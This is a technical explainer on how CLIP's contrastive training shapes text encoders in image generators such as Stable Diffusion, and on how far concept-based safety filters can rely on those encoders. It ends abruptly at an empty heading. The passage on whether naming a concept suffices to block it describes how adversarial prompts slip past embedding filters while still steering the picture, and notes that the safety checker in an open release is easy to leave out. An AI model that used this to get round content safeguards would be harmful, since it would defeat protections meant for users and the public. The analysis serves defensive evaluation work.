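# Contrastive image-text pretraining in text-to-image models: how it lets language steer pictures, and how far safety controls can rely on it

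## The parts of a text-to-image system and its safety controls

Contrastive image-text pretraining trains two neural networks together, one for text and one for images, so that a picture and its caption end up with similar numerical descriptions. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. Builders of text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written description (the prompt), soon adopted CLIP's text network to convert the prompt into numbers. Developers of safety tools use the same two networks to find sexual, violent or otherwise forbidden content in prompts and pictures, or to remove a concept from a generator.

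CLIP consists of a text encoder and an image encoder. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both from scratch on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet, which they gathered by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 words and phrases. The training task was to match the pictures in a large batch to their captions. The networks were given no list of categories, but the finished model can recognise a category from its name. To classify a picture, one writes "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a truck" and so on, runs each phrase through the text encoder, and picks the phrase whose output is closest to the image encoder's output for the picture. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, this method was as accurate as the original ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, without using any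 of the 1.28 million labelled photographs in ImageNet's training set. This is attractive for safety work because a filter for a new concept would need only the concept's name.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

"Closest" has an exact meaning here. Each encoder outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that one can treat as a point in space or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows:

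cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture of a cat has the embedding (3, 4, 0), the caption "a photo of a cat" has (4, 3, 0), and "a photo of a truck" has (0, 3, 4). All three arrows have length 5. The picture and the cat caption give (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96, and the picture and the truck caption give (0 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.48, so the cat caption is the closer match. Doubling every number in the cat caption's embedding would leave its score at 0.96, because the cosine depends only on direction. According to Lu's (2026) textbook on generative models, CLIP's final step scales every embedding to length 1, so the top line alone gives the cosine. Real embeddings typically have 768 or 1,024 entries instead of three.

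CLIP's final text and image embeddings lie in a shared space, where they can be compared. A direction in this space can represent a concept. For example, the embedding of the word "nudity" can serve as a concept vector, and a filter can block anything whose embedding has a cosine similarity with that vector above some threshold.

### One prompt, from words to picture

The German research group CompVis published an early version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator openly released in 2022, in the repository *stable-diffusion-v1-4*. The repository holds the system as separate parts: a tokenizer, a text encoder, a denoising network, an image decoder, a scheduler that sets the noise level at each step, and a safety checker.

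The tokenizer splits the prompt into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary (49,152 of them in the CLIP that Radford and colleagues describe) and adds a marker at the start and end. Common words stay whole, and rare ones are split into several pieces. The text encoder, a transformer, then assigns each piece a vector and revises it layer by layer, mixing in information only from earlier pieces. In "red bicycle", the vector for "bicycle" can therefore include information about "red", but not the reverse.

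The final vectors, one per word piece, are called token states. CLIP produces its pooled embedding, a single vector that summarises the whole prompt, by projecting the end marker's state into the shared space with one more linear step. To make pictures, early Stable Diffusion's denoising network uses the whole sequence of token states, each 768 numbers long, rather than the pooled embedding.

The picture begins as random noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work behind Stable Diffusion, saved a great deal of computation by denoising a compressed version of the image in place of the pixels themselves. In Stable Diffusion the compression shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so that a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 places with four numbers at each: 16,384 numbers, against 786,432 for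 the full-colour original. During training, the developers compress a captioned image, add a known amount of random noise, and adjust the network to predict that noise. The quantity they minimise is the average of

‖ε − ε̂(z, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise they added, z the noisy grid, t the step (which fixes how much noise there is), c the token states of the caption, and ε̂ the network's prediction. Generation runs the other way. The network predicts the noise in a grid of pure noise, the sampler removes part of it, and the cycle repeats, for anything from a few dozen steps to the 250 in some of the tests by Rombach and colleagues. The decoder then turns the clean grid into pixels, and a red bicycle appears. The text encoder runs only once per prompt; the same token states enter every step.

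Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder in their text-to-image model jointly with the denoising network, but Stable Diffusion's developers used CLIP's pretrained text encoder and kept its weights frozen. Stable Diffusion's denoising network therefore had to learn from captioned images how to use the token states that CLIP's encoder already produced.

### Cross-attention

Token states affect the picture through cross-attention, a type of layer that recurs throughout the denoising network. At each location in the grid the layer computes a query vector from the current state of the picture. From each token state it computes two more vectors, a key and a value. The dot product of the query with a key gives that word piece a score for that location, the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the location receives the weighted average of the values. For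 all locations at once:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Suppose that, ignoring the markers, the scaled scores at one location are 2 for "bicycle", 1 for "red" and 0 for each of the other four words. The softmax raises e to each score and divides each result by their total, which gives "bicycle" a weight of 52%, "red" 19% and the rest 7% each. The change to that patch of the picture therefore depends mostly on the value vector of "bicycle". A patch higher up may depend mainly on "wall".

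In Stable Diffusion these layers work on grids of 64, 32, 16 and 8 places a side, according to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023), which proposes a way of steering the weights during generation. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) plots the weights as maps for single words such as "bear" and "bird" in Google's generator Imagen, and *Divide-and-Denoise* (2026) describes averaging the maps across layers to get one map per word piece. Such a map shows which token states a region drew on, but not what those states contained. The state for "bicycle" may already include redness, so the bicycle's colour need not come from the state for "red".

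### Why the prompt counts for as much as it does

A denoising network that merely receives the prompt as an extra input may give it too little weight. The usual remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They trained one network for two jobs by replacing the condition with an empty one at random, so that the network learned to predict noise both with and without it. (A typical rate for the blanking is 10–20% of training examples, by Lu's account.) At each step of generation the sampler asks for both predictions and combines them:

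guided prediction = unprompted prediction + s × (prompted prediction − unprompted prediction)

The number s is the guidance scale. (Ho and Salimans write the same formula with a weight w = s − 1.) Both predictions reflect what pictures in general look like, so subtracting the unprompted prediction from the prompted one leaves the prompt's effect. With s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and with s = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1, the result goes past the prompted prediction. For example, if an entry is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a scale of 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, produces 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45.

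There is a probabilistic reading too. If the predictions were exact, each step would favour noisy pictures z, given a prompt c, in proportion to

p(z | c) × [p(z | c) / p(z)]^(s−1)

The bracket is large for pictures that are much more likely with the prompt than without it, that is, pictures from which one could guess the prompt. A higher scale raises the bracket to a higher power. Ho and Salimans point out that a real network's predictions need not match any such formula exactly, so this reading is only a guide to the behaviour.

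Guidance reduces variety, as *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) also notes. When Rombach and colleagues applied guidance at a scale of 1.5 to a model that draws ImageNet categories, precision (roughly, the share of generated images that resemble real ones) rose from 0.71 to 0.87, while recall (the share of the real images' variety that the model covers) fell from 0.62 to 0.48. The guidance formula also amplifies forbidden concepts in the token states in the same way as harmless ones.

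### Where a control can act

Some safety controls detect a concept, and others remove it. A detector leaves the generator unchanged and classifies each prompt or picture. It can miss the concept or raise a false alarm, and moving its threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Removal changes the system so that the same request produces a different picture. It fails when another wording still produces the concept, or when harmless related concepts disappear too.

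| Place | What a control does there | Detection or removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | drops unsafe images before training | removal, with a detector to choose the images |
| Prompt | classifies the wording | detection |
| Text embedding | tests the encoder's output for a concept, or alters it | either |
| Generator weights | retrains the network so that it stops depicting a concept | removal |
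| Finished image | classifies the picture, or compares its embedding with concept vectors | detection |

*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) surveys several detectors. Detoxify screens the words of a prompt. Latent Guard looks for harmful concepts in a representation learned from the text encoder's output. GuardT2I uses a language model to translate that output back into ordinary language, where a disguised request may be easier to spot. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker compares the finished picture with stored concept vectors, so it runs only after all the computing is done. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* therefore proposes stopping an unsafe generation partway. *InGuard* (2026) adds components at the text-encoding and denoising stages so that even a risky request returns a safe picture.

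Open release weakens the controls at some of these positions more than at others. Anyone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own computer can leave out the safety checker, since it is a separate part. Changes to the weights and the effects of cleaning the training data are included in every copy of the model.

*No Safe Dose* (2026) tests how far cleaning the training data reduces unsafe outputs. The researchers trained the same text-to-image model on collections of 100,000 to 8 million images, of which between 0% and 9.6% were unsafe, then had four safety classifiers grade 10,000 outputs from each model. Unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 26.4% as the unsafe share of the training data grew, but only under adversarial prompts, which are written to draw out content that a model should withhold. Stricter cleaning, which removed every image that any of the four classifiers flagged, still left 13.6%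 of outputs unsafe. Using a text encoder with its own safety training lowered that figure to 9.6%. The researchers could not trace the remaining unsafe outputs to any single direction that they could delete from the encoder, and they suspect the denoising network. Later fine-tuning on entirely safe images undid part of the gain, adding 8.7 percentage points. All these figures come from automatic classifiers, so some of the remaining unsafe outputs may be false alarms, but the rate is too high to treat clean data as a sufficient control.

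### Three measures

Evaluations of such controls lean on three numbers. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how far a set of generated images differs statistically from a reference set. An image-recognition network converts every image into a list of features, and the evaluator computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of those features for each set:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

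Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better. Guidance at a scale of 1.5 lowered the score of Rombach and colleagues' text-to-image model from 23.31 to 12.63 on a standard set of captioned photographs. The formula does not use the captions, so a generator that ignored its prompts could still score well.

The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt. It is the cosine similarity between their CLIP embeddings, usually multiplied by a constant. The score misses whatever CLIP's embeddings fail to capture, which matters when the control being tested also relies on CLIP. Together, FID and CLIP score measure how much a control worsens results on ordinary prompts. *No Safe Dose* found that filtering the data had no measurable effect on either.

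Attack success rate measures the benefit of a safety control as the share of adversarial prompts that still yield the forbidden content, so 30 successes from 200 prompts is a rate of 15%. The rate depends on how the attacker found the prompts, how many pictures each prompt may produce, and which classifier or person decides what counts as a success. A low rate on a fixed list of old prompts is weak evidence that the control will withstand prompts optimised against it.

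### Does naming a concept suffice to block it?

If a generator and a filter use the same learned concepts, a word that makes the generator produce a concept should also let the filter detect it. Concept-level censorship relies on the hope that whatever makes a prompt produce nudity also moves its embedding towards the embedding of "nudity", however the prompt is worded.

A safety control that compares a prompt's embedding with a concept vector may miss prompts that produce unsafe pictures. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* cites two attack methods, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, whose crafted prompts elicited unsafe pictures despite existing safeguards. In early Stable Diffusion, the generator uses the shared encoder's token states, while a comparison in the shared space uses its pooled embedding. An attacker therefore needs only one prompt whose token states steer the picture and whose pooled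 embedding stays clear of the concept vector. Many current generators also use language models as text encoders, alone or beside CLIP. FLUX.1, which Greenberg (2025) reconstructed from its source code in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, takes its token states from Google's language model T5 and only a pooled embedding from CLIP.

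## What contrastive training does to the text encoder

CLIP's text encoder starts with random weights, so at first nothing places the embedding of "dog" nearer to "labrador" than to "truck". Every such relation in the finished encoder comes from training it to match captions to pictures, over 32 passes through OpenAI's image-caption pairs.

### The loss

At each training step the two encoders process a batch of N image-caption pairs and produce an N by N table of cosine similarities, one for every picture with every caption. The matching pairs lie on the diagonal. The softmax turns each row into probabilities, which amount to a guess at the caption of that picture, and the loss for the row is minus the logarithm of the probability on the true caption. Each column gives a guess at the picture for one caption in the same way, which makes the loss symmetric:

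L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(aᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(aᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(aᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

Here aᵢⱼ is the cosine between picture i and caption j, and τ is a number called the temperature. This loss is usually called InfoNCE.

Cosines range only from −1 to 1, which is too narrow for the softmax to assign a high probability to any one match. Dividing them by τ widens the range. Training adjusts τ along with the networks' weights, starting from 0.07, which multiplies every cosine by 14.3. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier at 100 because training became unstable beyond that. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the finished model's multiplier is 100.

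Take a batch of two pairs, with invented cosines:

| | Caption A | Caption B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picture A | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Picture B | 0.20 | 0.30 |

At a scale of 14.3 the matched caption leads by 14.3 × 0.10 = 1.43, so it gets a probability of e^1.43 / (e^1.43 + 1) = 0.81, and the loss is −log 0.81 = 0.21. At a scale of 100 the lead is 10 and the loss is about 0.00005, so it can hardly fall any further, even though the matched cosine is only 0.30.

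Only the difference of 0.10 affects the loss, so adding 0.50 to all four cosines would not change it. Training therefore determines which caption ranks first for a picture, and by what margin, but not how high the cosines are, so a good match can have a low cosine. Anyone who wants to block everything above a certain cosine has to find that threshold by trial, because the loss does not provide one.

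OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each table held more than a billion cosines and each picture had 32,767 wrong captions. If every wrong caption scored 0.20 and the right one scored 0.30, the right caption would get a probability of only 0.40, even at a scale of 100, because thousands of tiny terms in the denominator add up. Widening the gap from 0.10 to 0.20 would bring the loss back down to 0.00007. A larger batch therefore requires a wider gap to reach the same loss, and it is also more likely to contain a second caption that nearly fits.

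The logarithm of each fraction splits into two parts. One rewards a high cosine for the matched pair, and the other penalises high cosines across the whole row or column. The second part prevents the trivial solution in which both encoders send everything to the same point. It also helps the encoders learn weaker features, as Ren and Li (2023) show in *On the Importance of Contrastive Loss in Multimodal Learning*. They analysed linear encoders on artificial data in which both halves of each pair are generated from the same hidden features, such as whether an object is present, and some features affect the data more strongly than others. Training on matched pairs alone can align the two encoders but leave an embedding that depends almost entirely on the strongest feature. With mismatched pairs in the loss, the encoders provably recover all the features at about equal strength. Real encoders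 are far from linear, and the proof uses an artificial temperature schedule to separate the aligning and balancing phases. Still, the result gives a reason why a faint concept can get its own direction, since mismatched pairs that differ in that concept push it apart from the rest.

### Why OpenAI chose matching over captioning

Before trying to match images with captions, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained an image network together with a transformer that predicted the exact words of each caption. The transformer had 63 million parameters and already used twice the computing power of the image network. A much simpler model, which predicted only the set of words in each caption and not their order (a bag of words), learned to recognise ImageNet categories three times faster. Replacing that prediction task with the contrastive one made learning another four times faster.

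Their explanation is that people write many different things beside a picture, so predicting the exact words is hard, and much of the effort teaches the model little about the picture. Matching takes less effort because the model needs only enough information to tell one caption from the others in the batch. But this training also does little to make the text encoder preserve distinctions that rarely decide a match, such as negation or which adjective belongs to which noun.

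On the text side, the loss uses only the pooled embedding, which comes from the end marker. Early Stable Diffusion also uses the final-layer states of the other tokens. Training shapes those states indirectly, because the same weights compute the state at every position and because the end marker's state depends on the earlier words' states in lower layers.

### How the word "dog" comes to lie among the breeds

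Trained CLIP embeddings capture fairly well that labradors are dogs and dogs are animals, even though the captions are a flat list without these relations. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the embeddings follow this taxonomy and worked out a mechanism for it in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*.

They call the property hierarchical angular separation. Take a tree of concepts with an embedding h for each. The property holds if, for every concept u that has descendants, every descendant v of u, and every concept w that is neither below u nor above it,

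cos(h_u, h_v) > cos(h_u, h_w)

"Dog" must be closer to "labrador" and "corgi" than to "cat" or "truck". Its ancestors, such as "animal", are exempt from the comparison. To measure how far real embeddings fall short, one takes u's cosine with its least similar descendant and counts the share of unrelated concepts that reach or exceed it. If the least similar breed has a cosine of 0.60 with "dog", and 30 of 1,000 unrelated concepts score at least 0.60, the violation rate at "dog" is 3%. (In their measurements Nguyen and colleagues loosened the threshold a little, so that one odd descendant could not decide the result.)

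The tree came from WordNet, a database of English words that arranges nouns by kind, and the pictures came from ImageNet. Each concept's image embedding was an average over its pictures. The average for "dog" includes the photographs used for "labrador", and that overlap alone makes random noise look almost perfectly hierarchical, with a violation rate of 1.2%. Nguyen and colleagues therefore used separate halves of the data to compute each concept's embedding and the embeddings it was compared with, which raised the rate for noise to 76%. They also repeated every measurement with the categories shuffled around the tree.

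| Image representation | Violations | Violations with shuffled categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Untrained image encoder | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| OpenAI's trained CLIP | 2.95% | 32.9% |
| Random noise | 76.0% | 76.3% |

So a rough taxonomy exists in the pixels before any learning, remains in the output of a randomly weighted network, and becomes much cleaner with training. Nobody has explained why pixels contain so much of it. Text lacks this initial structure. Untrained text encoders violated the ordering far more often, at all levels of the tree, and only the trained ones had low violation rates. Newer contrastive models such as SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2 showed the same difference between text and images.

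The proposed mechanism relies on people captioning the same kind of picture with more or less general words. People may caption a photograph of a labrador "labrador", "dog" or "animal". The caption "dog" also goes with pictures of every other breed. The loss pulls the embedding of "dog" towards the embeddings of all these pictures, and the best compromise is near their average. The embedding of "animal" moves towards a broader average in the same way. If the picture averages already form a taxonomy, the text embeddings will have the same structure.

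To turn this into a theorem, Nguyen and colleagues held the image embeddings fixed and treated each concept's text embedding as a free vector, with no network behind it. They first replaced InfoNCE with a linear loss. It rewards the dot product of each caption with its own picture, subtracts the average dot products for wrong captions and wrong pictures, and adds a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the text vectors. The reward is linear and the penalty quadratic, so setting the derivative to zero gives the best text vector for concept k directly:

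vₖ = (κNₖ/λ) (mₖ − ξₖm)

Here mₖ is the average embedding of the Nₖ pictures with caption k, m is the average over all N pictures, and κ is a constant slightly above 1. With M concepts and plenty of data, ξₖ is roughly 1/2 + N/(2MNₖ). For a concept with the average number of pictures, N/M, ξₖ is about 1, and the text vector points in the direction from m to mₖ. For rarer captions, ξₖ is larger, so the text vector has more of the overall average subtracted.

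In an invented example with equally many pictures of each kind, the average labrador picture is (5, 3, 1), the average corgi (5, 3, −1) and the average truck (5, −6, 0). The average dog is then (5, 3, 0) and the average of everything is (5, 0, 0). With ξ = 1 throughout, the text vectors point along (0, 3, 1) for "labrador", (0, 3, 0) for "dog" and (0, −6, 0) for "truck". Among the image averages, dog has a cosine of 0.99 with labrador and 0.15 with truck. Among the text vectors, the cosines are 0.95 and −1, so dog is still closer to labrador than to truck.

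The theorem states when the order survives in general. It assumes that

- pictures scatter at random around a prototype for their category, with equally many pictures per category;
- the pictures captioned "dog" come in equal numbers from every breed;
- the prototype for "dog" is exactly the average of the breeds' prototypes.

If the subtraction and the random scatter are small relative to the lengths of the prototypes, then with high probability the violation rate at each text concept is no higher than the share of unrelated concepts that violate, or nearly violate, the ordering on the image side. InfoNCE has no closed-form solution, but when the penalty λ is large, its solution has the same leading term with slightly different constants, so a similar guarantee holds.

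The theorem's smallness condition fails on real CLIP embeddings for all three encoders that Nguyen and colleagues tried, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. Even so, when given the real picture averages from OpenAI's CLIP, the formula produced text vectors with a violation rate of 9.6%, against 2.95% for the pictures. The formula does better than the theorem guarantees because the proof has to allow for each vector moving in the worst possible direction, whereas the formula moves all of them along the same line, and the effects largely cancel.

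The experiments with scrambled captions are better evidence for the mechanism. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the pictures and the frequency of each caption but shuffled the general captions among the pictures, the 9.6% rose to 54%. They also trained both encoders from scratch on ImageNet's training pictures with the ordinary loss. Captions drawn from a category and its ancestors gave the fewest text violations from the first pass onwards, while captions that always named the narrowest category gave more. With shuffled captions, the rate stayed high. Each caption was a stock phrase around one category name, much tidier than web text, but the experiment did test training both networks together, which the theorem doesn't cover.

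### The modality gap

In the invented example, every picture had a 5 in its first place and every text vector had a 0. Real contrastive models separate pictures and text in a similar way, so the two share a space only in the sense that their embeddings can be compared. Liang and colleagues, who first described this modality gap, embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions with CLIP and found the two kinds of embedding in completely separate regions. The centres of the two groups were 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius 1.

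The clouds of picture and text embeddings differ in shape as well as position, so sliding one onto the other does not merge them. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Compromise*, subtracted each cloud's mean, which cut the distance between the centres from 0.69 to 0.02, but the average cosine distance between matched pairs was still 0.685. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, found that two of the embedding's several hundred dimensions are enough to tell pictures from texts without error. They also ranked each category's neighbours by distance, once among the picture embeddings and once among the text embeddings. On sets of 100 categories, the two rankings ordered roughly half of all pairs differently, about as many as two random rankings would. That is hard to reconcile with a taxonomy shared by pictures and texts, unless the rankings agree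 on closely related categories and differ on the many unrelated ones.

The gap has three main explanations. The first, from Liang and colleagues, is initialisation. An untrained deep network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In a randomly weighted ResNet, the average cosine between pairs of embeddings was 0.99, even when the inputs were noise. The trained text encoder keeps some of this narrowness, with an average cosine of 0.51 between arbitrary captions. Two networks with different random weights produce different cones, so the gap exists before training begins. But initialisation does not fully explain it. When Liang and colleagues rotated the text embeddings before training to reduce the gap to 0.04, training widened it again to 0.75. Without the rotation, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30.

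A second explanation is that the loss itself causes the gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes training runs that still ended with a gap after the other suspected causes were removed, and proposes the name "contrastive gap". Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) give the cleanest demonstration in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. They gave two identical small networks the same starting weights and trained them on two distorted copies of the same handwritten digits, so there was only one kind of data and no initial gap. At a temperature of 0.01, the value CLIP reaches by the end of training, the networks' outputs moved 0.75 apart, and a simple classifier could always identify which network an embedding came from. At temperatures of about 0.09 and above, the gap nearly vanished.

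Their analysis depends on mistakes that the networks cannot avoid. Suppose that in the two-pair batch the wrong caption's cosine is 0.10 higher than the right one's. At a scale of 100, the loss is 10. Halving all the differences between cosines lowers that loss to 5, while the loss for a pair that was right by 0.10 rises only from 0.00005 to 0.007. Squeezing the cosines together therefore reduces the overall loss whenever some errors remain. It leaves the ranking intact but keeps matched cosines well below 1, and the captions end up in a tight cluster at a distance from the pictures.

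The third explanation is that captions contain less information than images. A photograph may show a dog, a sofa, the light and the time of year, while its caption mentions only the dog. Schrodi and colleagues argue that the image encoder cannot match the caption exactly because it has no access to it, so the remaining way to lower the loss is to push mismatched pictures and captions further apart. They tested this with artificial pictures of digits that varied in colour, thickness and other attributes. The gap after training was smaller when the captions listed more attributes, and training with complete captions closed even a large initial gap. With real web pictures, models trained on whole captions had a smaller gap than models trained on a half or a quarter of each caption.

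*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) offers a counterexample in which two pictures share one caption. The caption contains less information than the pictures, yet the loss is lowest when all three embeddings coincide, so missing information is not enough by itself to produce the gap. However, the example has no second caption for the pictures to move away from, and the argument of Schrodi and colleagues depends on such competition.

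The last two explanations probably belong together as one. Sparse captions cause errors that no encoder can avoid, and at a low temperature, separating the clouds reduces the loss from those errors. Even the two copies of a digit in Mager and colleagues' experiment had different random crops and noise, so neither copy fully determined the other. The combined explanation is also supported by a simulation by Liang and colleagues, in which closing the gap at low temperature raised the loss only when some items were closer to the wrong partner than to the right one.

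Narrowing the modality gap doesn't have to reduce accuracy. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that narrowing it after training can make a model worse, but changing the training works better. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, drawing a small share of the mismatched pairs from within one medium (picture against picture, text against text), so that moving the image and text embeddings apart no longer lowered the loss. The distance between their centres was 0.12, against 0.88 with the ordinary loss, and accuracy on ImageNet was 54.0%, against 51.9%. Raising the temperature to 0.7 also closed the gap, but accuracy fell to 15.5%.

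Because of the gap, a safety filter can't use the same cosine threshold for prompts and pictures. Comparing a prompt with the word "nudity" stays within the text cloud, while comparing a picture with that word crosses the gap, so the two kinds of cosine lie on different scales.

### Actions, contexts and categories such as "hateful"

Nguyen and colleagues' theory and measurements concern categories of objects. A content policy also covers actions (strangling someone), contexts (a naked body in a medical textbook or in pornography) and judgements such as "hateful". No comparable result exists for these, and the mechanism gives some reason to expect the encoder to represent them in a less orderly way.

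Contrastive training needs captions that name the concept on pictures that show it. In the simplified model, two concepts that never appear in a caption receive identical text vectors. A real text encoder would not make them identical, because it builds every embedding from shared word pieces, but the theory then no longer determines where an unseen concept lands. The deciding factor is how reliably a caption mentions a property when the picture has it, not how often the word occurs overall. Schrodi and colleagues found that words for attributes are more common than words for objects in the captions of LAION-2B, a large public training set, yet most of the 98 contrastive models they examined distinguish objects more sharply. In their experiments with artificial digits, whichever property every caption mentioned came to dominate the embedding, whether it was colour, thickness or the digit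 itself. People who post a picture of a dog often write "dog", but people who post a hateful picture presumably seldom write "hateful", and the pictures captioned with that word may not be the ones a policy forbids.

The mechanism also requires that the average of a category's pictures differ from the average of all pictures. Photographs of dogs are likely to meet this condition because they resemble one another. A category that includes a racist caricature, a photograph of a rally and a slur printed over a landscape is so varied that its average may lie close to the overall average. The formula subtracts the overall average, so the text vector for such a category could be mostly noise. "Nudity" is a better candidate for a concept vector because it has a recognisable look and captions often name it.

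## What a single similarity score can and cannot distinguish

A filter that recognises both "child" and "wine" still has to determine who has the wine. "A man with wine and a child with juice" and "a man with juice and a child with wine" contain the same words, but a content policy may allow the first and forbid the second. Researchers use the term "binding" for matching each property to the right person or object. CLIP mostly fails at binding when cosine similarity is the only measure. Given a picture and two captions that swap the properties, it often does little better than chance at picking the right one.

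Some researchers have offered proofs that no embedding space like CLIP's could avoid this failure. But others have trained simple classifiers on CLIP's embeddings that identify, almost without error, which colour belongs to which object.

### Four conditions for an ideal space

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, asked whether any arrangement of pictures and texts on a sphere could handle the tasks that people give CLIP. They assumed perfect encoders that put everything in the best available place, and set four conditions:

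- Basic content. A picture of a cube is closer to "cube" than to "sphere", and a picture of a cube and a sphere is closer to either word than to "cone". Two pictures of the same object in different colours or positions are closer to each other than to a picture of something else.
- Attribute binding. A red cube is closer to the word "red" than a blue cube is, and a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere does not have the same embedding as a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere.
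- Spatial relations. Moving an object, or changing its relation to another object, changes the embedding. Pictures that share a location or relation are closer than pictures that do not.
- Negation. "Not a chair" is less similar to "chair", and to a picture of a chair, than any other text is. "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" are more similar to each other than "chair" and "penguin" are, since many pictures fit both denials.

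Kang and colleagues argue that a space which meets the first condition cannot meet any of the others. (Their abstract rules out every pair of conditions, but the proofs all start from the first.)

### How the proof loses the pairing

Write i(x) for the embedding of a typical picture of object x, and i(x, y) for a picture of x and y together. That picture should be close to pictures of x and of y and far from everything else, so Kang and colleagues place it where it maximises

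i(x, y)·i(x) + i(x, y)·i(y) − Σ i(x, y)·i(z)

with the sum running over all other objects z. Adding and subtracting the terms for x and y turns this into

i(x, y) · [2i(x) + 2i(y) − Σ i(all objects)]

If the object embeddings spread evenly in all directions, the last sum is close to zero, and the best i(x, y) points in the same direction as i(x) + i(y). A scene's embedding is then the sum of its objects' embeddings, rescaled to length 1.

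The next step adds colours. By the first condition, a red cube has to stay close to cubes in general, and by the second it has to move towards the word "red". Kang and colleagues therefore write

i(red cube) = (1 − δ) i(cube) + p t(red)

where t(red) is the embedding of the word, δ is small, and p is the number that brings the length back to 1. If "red" is equally close to cubes and spheres, p is the same for both. A red cube with a blue sphere then adds up to

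(1 − δ) [i(cube) + i(sphere)] + p t(red) + q t(blue)

and a blue cube with a red sphere adds up to exactly the same thing.

Suppose the four entries of a vector stand for red, blue, cube and sphere. A red cube is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue sphere is (0, 1, 0, 1), so their sum is (1, 1, 1, 1). A blue cube, (0, 1, 1, 0), and a red sphere, (1, 0, 0, 1), have the same sum. Each object's vector records its colour, but the sum doesn't show which colour belongs to which shape.

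### An assumption the conditions do not contain

The algebra is correct, but the proof assumes more than the conditions state. The basic content condition requires only that objects in the picture rank above absent ones. The proof replaces this ranking with a single best point, although many other points also rank the objects correctly. It also assumes that "red" shifts a cube and a sphere in the same way.

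*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) wrote the demands for content and binding as explicit inequalities and showed that one space can satisfy them all for scenes with up to half as many objects as the space has dimensions, or 256 objects in 512 dimensions. Any proof of impossibility therefore needs a further assumption. The natural candidate is additivity, meaning that a caption's embedding depends only on which words it contains. The proof is then short, because two captions with the same words have the same embedding, so any picture gets the same similarity score with both.

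Adding a fifth number to the example lets the space distinguish the two scenes. The number is 0.5 for a red cube or a blue sphere, and −0.5 for a blue cube or a red sphere. The scenes now sum to (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1, −1), with a cosine of 0.6 between them. The word "cube", as (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), still has a cosine of 0.45 with both scenes, while a word for an absent shape, with its own separate direction, has a cosine of 0. The fifth number depends on colour and shape jointly, as a product does, so no sum of a colour term and a shape term can reproduce it. Kang and colleagues tried adding random terms and found that the cosine between the two pairings stayed near 1. Their condition as written requires only a cosine below 1, so even that result would satisfy it.

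The proof describes an additive space, and CLIP's space is nearly additive, although nothing requires it to be. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, estimated a vector for each colour, shape or similar property by averaging over many scenes, then tried to rebuild the embeddings of two-object scenes by addition. Sums of these concept vectors accounted for up to 84% of the variance in text embeddings and 71% in image embeddings. Sums of whole-object vectors (one for "red cube", another for "blue cube") accounted for more, up to 92% and 84%. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that contrastive text encoders are nearly as additive as Word2Vec, an older model that gives every word a fixed vector, whereas the language model BERT is not.

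Lo tested how well 18 text encoders register which colour belongs to which object, by comparing captions such as "a red car and a blue dog" with versions in which the colours were swapped. The average distance between the two embeddings ranged from 0.195 to 0.321, or cosines of roughly 0.98 to 0.95. A picture's similarity scores for the two captions cannot differ by more than the distance between their embeddings. The difference can be even smaller for relations. According to *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), flipping a colour in a caption left the final state of CLIP's end marker at a cosine of 0.943 with the original, while flipping a relation left it at 0.992.

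### Relations, negation and "or"

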